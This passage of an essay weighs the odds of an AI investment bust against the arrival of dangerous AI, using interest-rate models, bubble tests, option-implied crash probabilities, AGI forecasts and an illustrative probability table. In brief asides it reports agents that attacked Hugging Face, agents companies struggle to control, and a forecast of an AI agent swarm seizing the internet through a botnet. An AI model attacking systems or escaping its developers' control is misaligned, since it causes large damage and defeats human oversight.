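A frontier developer may fare better, because its income can grow with the economy. If the required return (r) rises from 10% to 14% while expected growth (g) rises from 5% to 9%, the share-price formula D / (r − g) gives the same price for a given dividend (D). Chow and colleagues call the effect on share prices ambiguous. Expectations of explosive growth could therefore ruin neoclouds with fixed-price contracts and leave the strongest developers unharmed. A fear of extinction would raise interest rates without raising expected growth, so it would hurt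 nearly everyone.

Economists disagree about whether interest rates would rise. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% and the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. If that is right, low bond yields don't show that investors have ruled out transformative AI. But in the same model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%, so a company that sold shares to build data centres would have to offer an expected return above 20%, even with the risk-free rate near zero.

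An earlier model by the same economist gave the opposite result, so the direction of the effect evidently depends on the assumptions. Maresca (2025) found that changing beliefs about transformative AI could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough, as households try to build up wealth in advance, and warned of the consequences for financial stability.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) identifies another difficulty, which is that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth provides. People may feel little need to save if it provides more of the goods they already buy, but they may save as much as they can if it provides a cure for ageing that nobody can buy today at any price. The extinction half of the argument also has a weakness. Savings are useful only in futures where people survive, so someone who fears extinction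 may still save for those futures.

Interest rates did rise in 2026, but not obviously for these reasons. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), government bond yields reached their highest levels in nearly two decades in several rich countries. The Bank attributes the rise in Britain mainly to higher expected policy rates, driven by energy prices and resilient growth. It also notes that AI investment increases the demand for capital, which may be pushing up real rates worldwide. The construction boom that makes models more capable therefore also makes borrowing more expensive for the companies doing the building. This is a simpler common cause, because it doesn't require anyone to expect extinction or explosive growth.

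The Bank's report describes both risks growing at once. In it, the Bank warns about AI financing, AI agents that companies struggle to control, and the increasing threat of cyberattacks to the financial system. A serious AI attack on banks could start a financial crisis and, on the same day, show that dangerous AI had arrived.

### How likely is a bust?

The Bank of England calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thinks trouble in one area is now more likely to spread. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. These figures are better evidence of how much damage a bust would do than of how likely one is.

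Wang and Chen combine several of the tests economists use to detect bubbles. One compares the logarithm of an asset's price with the logarithm of its estimated fundamental value. A share that trades at $150 when its expected profits justify $100 scores ln(150) − ln(100), or about 0.41. A high score could mean that the price is too high or that the estimate left something out. Another test checks for explosive prices by fitting the equation p(t) = a + ρp(t−1), where p is the price, to many stretches of past data. If ρ is above 1, each rise tends to bring a larger one.

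Wang and Chen, who see bubbles in only some parts of the industry, also cite research showing that when an industry's share prices rise very steeply, a crash becomes more likely but average returns don't fall. For example, if half of such industries gain another 50% and the rest lose 40%, investors make 5% on average. These tests can flag a suspicious price but can't predict when a crash will happen.

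Option prices do imply a probability. An option to sell a share at half its present price is worth much more if the price swings widely. From the option's price, traders work out the "implied volatility", a measure of how much the share is likely to move in a year. In 2024, Todd noted that Nvidia's was about 60% and put the chance of its shares losing more than half their value within a year at about 15%. The standard formula gives a similar answer:

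chance of halving = N(−[ln 2 + (r − σ²/2)T] / (σ√T))

N is the cumulative normal distribution, r is the interest rate, σ is the volatility and T is the time in years. With r at 5%, σ at 60% and T at one year, the chance is about 17%.

Some readers disagreed with Todd's figure of 15%. One looked up the option's delta, which was about 5%. Delta is the amount an option's price changes when the share moves by $1, and traders often use it as a rough probability that the option will pay out. But it is a poor guide for an option to sell at a price so far below the current one. If the share was at $900 and the volatility was 55%, the formula gives an option to sell at $450 a delta of 5%, a 14% chance of paying out and a price of about $13.50, close to the $13 the readers were looking at. So Todd and his critics could have been reading the same market correctly, but Todd's 15% was the better estimate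 of the probability the price implied.

By mid-November 2026, Nvidia had lost about a third of its peak value, so a further fall of a quarter would take it to half the peak. The table shows how the chance of that further fall depends on volatility, using the same formula and a 5% interest rate.

| Implied volatility | Chance of ending the year at less than half the current price | Chance of ending the year at less than half the October peak |
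|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | 34% |
| 60% | 17% | 40% |

The true chances are probably somewhat lower, because option sellers charge extra for insuring others against a crash. More importantly, a halving of Nvidia's share price would be a fall at only one company. Its shares fell that far in 2022, and developers kept training better models.

Bets on an AI crash have the same problem of definition. One person who proposed such a bet online guessed that a crash that year had a 40% chance, but asked for odds of seven to one, which would be profitable at any chance above 12.5%. The discussion turned to whether a crash of the whole stock market should count. The proposer also wanted to measure how much money investors and customers were putting into AI companies, which affects research more directly than share prices do.

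### How soon could dangerous AI arrive?

Most long-range forecasts are about AGI. In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed these forecasts for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

| Source of the forecast | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| Some leaders of frontier developers | Within one to four years |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | The 2030s |
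| AI researchers, on machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, on the full automation of labour | 2116 |

The last two rows come from the same survey, so the 69-year gap between them shows how much the dates depend on the question asked. The survey dates from 2023, before reasoning models and well before Astra. In 2022, researchers' estimate of when machines would outperform people at every task was 13 years later than in the 2023 survey.

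AI can also be dangerous without being AGI. Astra can break into well-defended software although it can't do every job, and a model could help with a biological weapon without being able to run a company. So dangerous AI could arrive well before the dates in the table.

A bust would change some of these forecasts. Models based on computing power extend past trends in hardware and investment, so their forecasts depend on continued investment. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as a useful signal of what is coming, and a bust would weaken that signal.

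Amodei's September essay contains the most alarming recent forecast from the head of an AI developer. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be far above California's threshold for a catastrophe.

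This worry assumes that agents become much more capable while still behaving as badly as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and the leading company has the least to lose from one. But METR's reviewers also found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so Amodei isn't the only source for the claim of acceleration. His dates for the botnet have no comparable support.

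A bust in 2027 would come too late to help if he is right about the dates, but it could matter a lot if he is wrong by a few years. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend them on making AI behave as intended. A bust might provide that time, but it could also take away the money for that work.

### Combining the two forecasts

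The evidence doesn't settle either probability, but an example covering 2027 through 2029 shows how they relate. In this example, a bust is a large and lasting fall in AI financing and spending, and dangerous AI is a system that could help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a bust is 40%. A 15% chance each year, like Todd's figure for Nvidia, adds up to about 39% over three years (1 − 0.85³). This is probably on the high side, since share prices can halve without a fall in spending. Suppose also that the chance of dangerous AI is 50% without a bust and 35% with one. Out of 100 imagined futures:

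| | Dangerous AI | No dangerous AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bust | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| No bust | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Both happen in 14 of the 100 futures. If the two were unrelated, a bust would happen in 40% of the 44 futures with dangerous AI, or 17.6 of them. So in this example a bust makes dangerous AI less likely, but there is still a 14% chance of both.

If a bust had no effect on AI progress, dangerous AI would appear in 20 of the 40 futures with a bust. If neither event tends to come sooner, dangerous AI would come first in about ten of those 20 and the bust in the other ten. A bust can't delay a system that already exists, so it can only change the ten futures where it comes first. To bring the total from 20 down to 14, it must prevent dangerous AI before 2030 in six of those ten. That leaves a 10% chance that both happen with dangerous AI first and a 4% chance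 that both happen with the bust first.

In this example, the danger is therefore more likely to come before the bust, even though no accident or court order causes the bust. That order would be even more likely if an accident did cause the bust, and less likely if the bust came early. If the price falls of autumn 2026 led to a spending cut in early 2027, for instance, these dangers would have little time to come first.

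The chance of both is 40% × 35%, or 14%, and the 50% doesn't affect it. People who agree on the chance of a bust but disagree about whether the two can happen together must disagree about the 35%.

| Belief about a bust | Chance of dangerous AI if there is a bust | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| It happens mainly when AI has already stalled | 5% | 2% |
| It stops all further progress, but danger may come first | 25% | 10% |
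| It delays dangerous AI | 35% | 14% |
| It makes no difference | 50% | 20% |
| It drives companies to gamble on automated research | 60% | 24% |

The second row shows that even a bust that ended AI research overnight would leave a 10% chance of both happening, because the danger would come first in ten of the 100 futures. Anyone who puts the chance much lower has to believe both that AI research needs investors' money and that investors will mostly pull out in futures where the technology was already failing.
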